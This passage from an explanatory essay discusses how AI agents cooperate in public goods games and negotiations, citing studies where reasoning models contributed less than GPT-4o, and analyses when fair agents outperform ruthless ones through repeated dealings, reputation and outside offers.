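- An agent that maximises the total payoff should cooperate even with a constant defector, because 5 + 0 is more than 2 + 2. It gets nothing itself.
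- An agent that cares only about equality is as satisfied with 2 each as with 3 each, so it has no reason to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.
- An agent that follows the norm against betraying cooperators can defect against a defector without breaking its norm.

The last of these is best suited to competing with ruthless agents, because it treats cooperative partners well without rewarding uncooperative ones. In a bargaining problem, though, it would still have to tell betrayal from an honest disagreement about fairness.

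### Reasoning and free-riding

More capable models might abandon a cooperative habit because they can work out that it costs them money. Researchers test this with *public goods games*, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and the game doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes all their points, each ends with 200. But a player who contributes 100 gets back only 50 from that contribution, so in a single round each player does better to keep their points and take a share of what the others contribute.

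*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in a public goods game, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed only 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step also made it less cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studied repeated games in which agents could choose to join an institution that allowed sanctions. Some ordinary models kept cooperation high, but reasoning models such as the o1 series struggled to cooperate.

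The failure in repeated games is more troubling. In a single round, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing, so o1 may have solved that problem correctly. But when players meet again and can punish free-riders, an agent that reasons well about the future should often see that cooperation is in its interest.

Reasoning had a different effect in the negotiation competition. The overall winner, NegoMate, analysed its objectives, the value of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. The preprint's best all-round entry, which used the same approach, reached a deal 81% of the time. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

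The rules of the games probably explain much of the difference. A free-rider can take its share of the pool without anyone's consent, but a negotiator gets nothing until its counterpart agrees. A negotiator that reasons about its own interests therefore has to consider what the other side will accept, which makes a deal more likely, though not necessarily a fair one.

Developers have since replaced the models in both free-riding studies. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 agents reached truces over their incompatible assignments, but that doesn't establish whether current models would free-ride, because an agent that readily calls a truce might still leave others to provide a shared benefit.

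### Where a fair agent does well

Repeated dealings help a fair agent because a ruthless one can lose its partner. Suppose a manufacturer with only one buyer accepts the volume contract once, then finds another. The ruthless retailer earns 4 and then nothing, while a retailer with a fair agent earns 2 every month and has earned more in total by the third. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, so their results don't capture this benefit. They suggest that agents that remember earlier negotiations might gain more from warmth, or do best by varying their approach over time.

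Repeated dealings don't deter a ruthless retailer that can find a new manufacturer every month, because it earns 4 each time. But if more than half of manufacturers check its reputation and refuse to deal with it, it averages less than the 2 that a fair retailer would earn. Sanctions can have the same effect if someone is willing to take a loss to impose them.

Manufacturers also need other offers. A manufacturer with an offer worth 1.5 elsewhere will turn down the volume contract out of self-interest, without needing a fairness norm or a long memory. If most manufacturers have such an offer, even a selfish retailer should propose the flexible contract, and a principal loses nothing by using a fair agent.

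A small supplier with one large customer may have to keep dealing with that customer's agent even if the agent is ruthless in every negotiation. If their contract is also confidential, other suppliers will never find out what terms the supplier accepted. The customer then loses money by using a fair agent, so it will probably use one only if it values fairness for its own sake or if a law or marketplace rule requires it.
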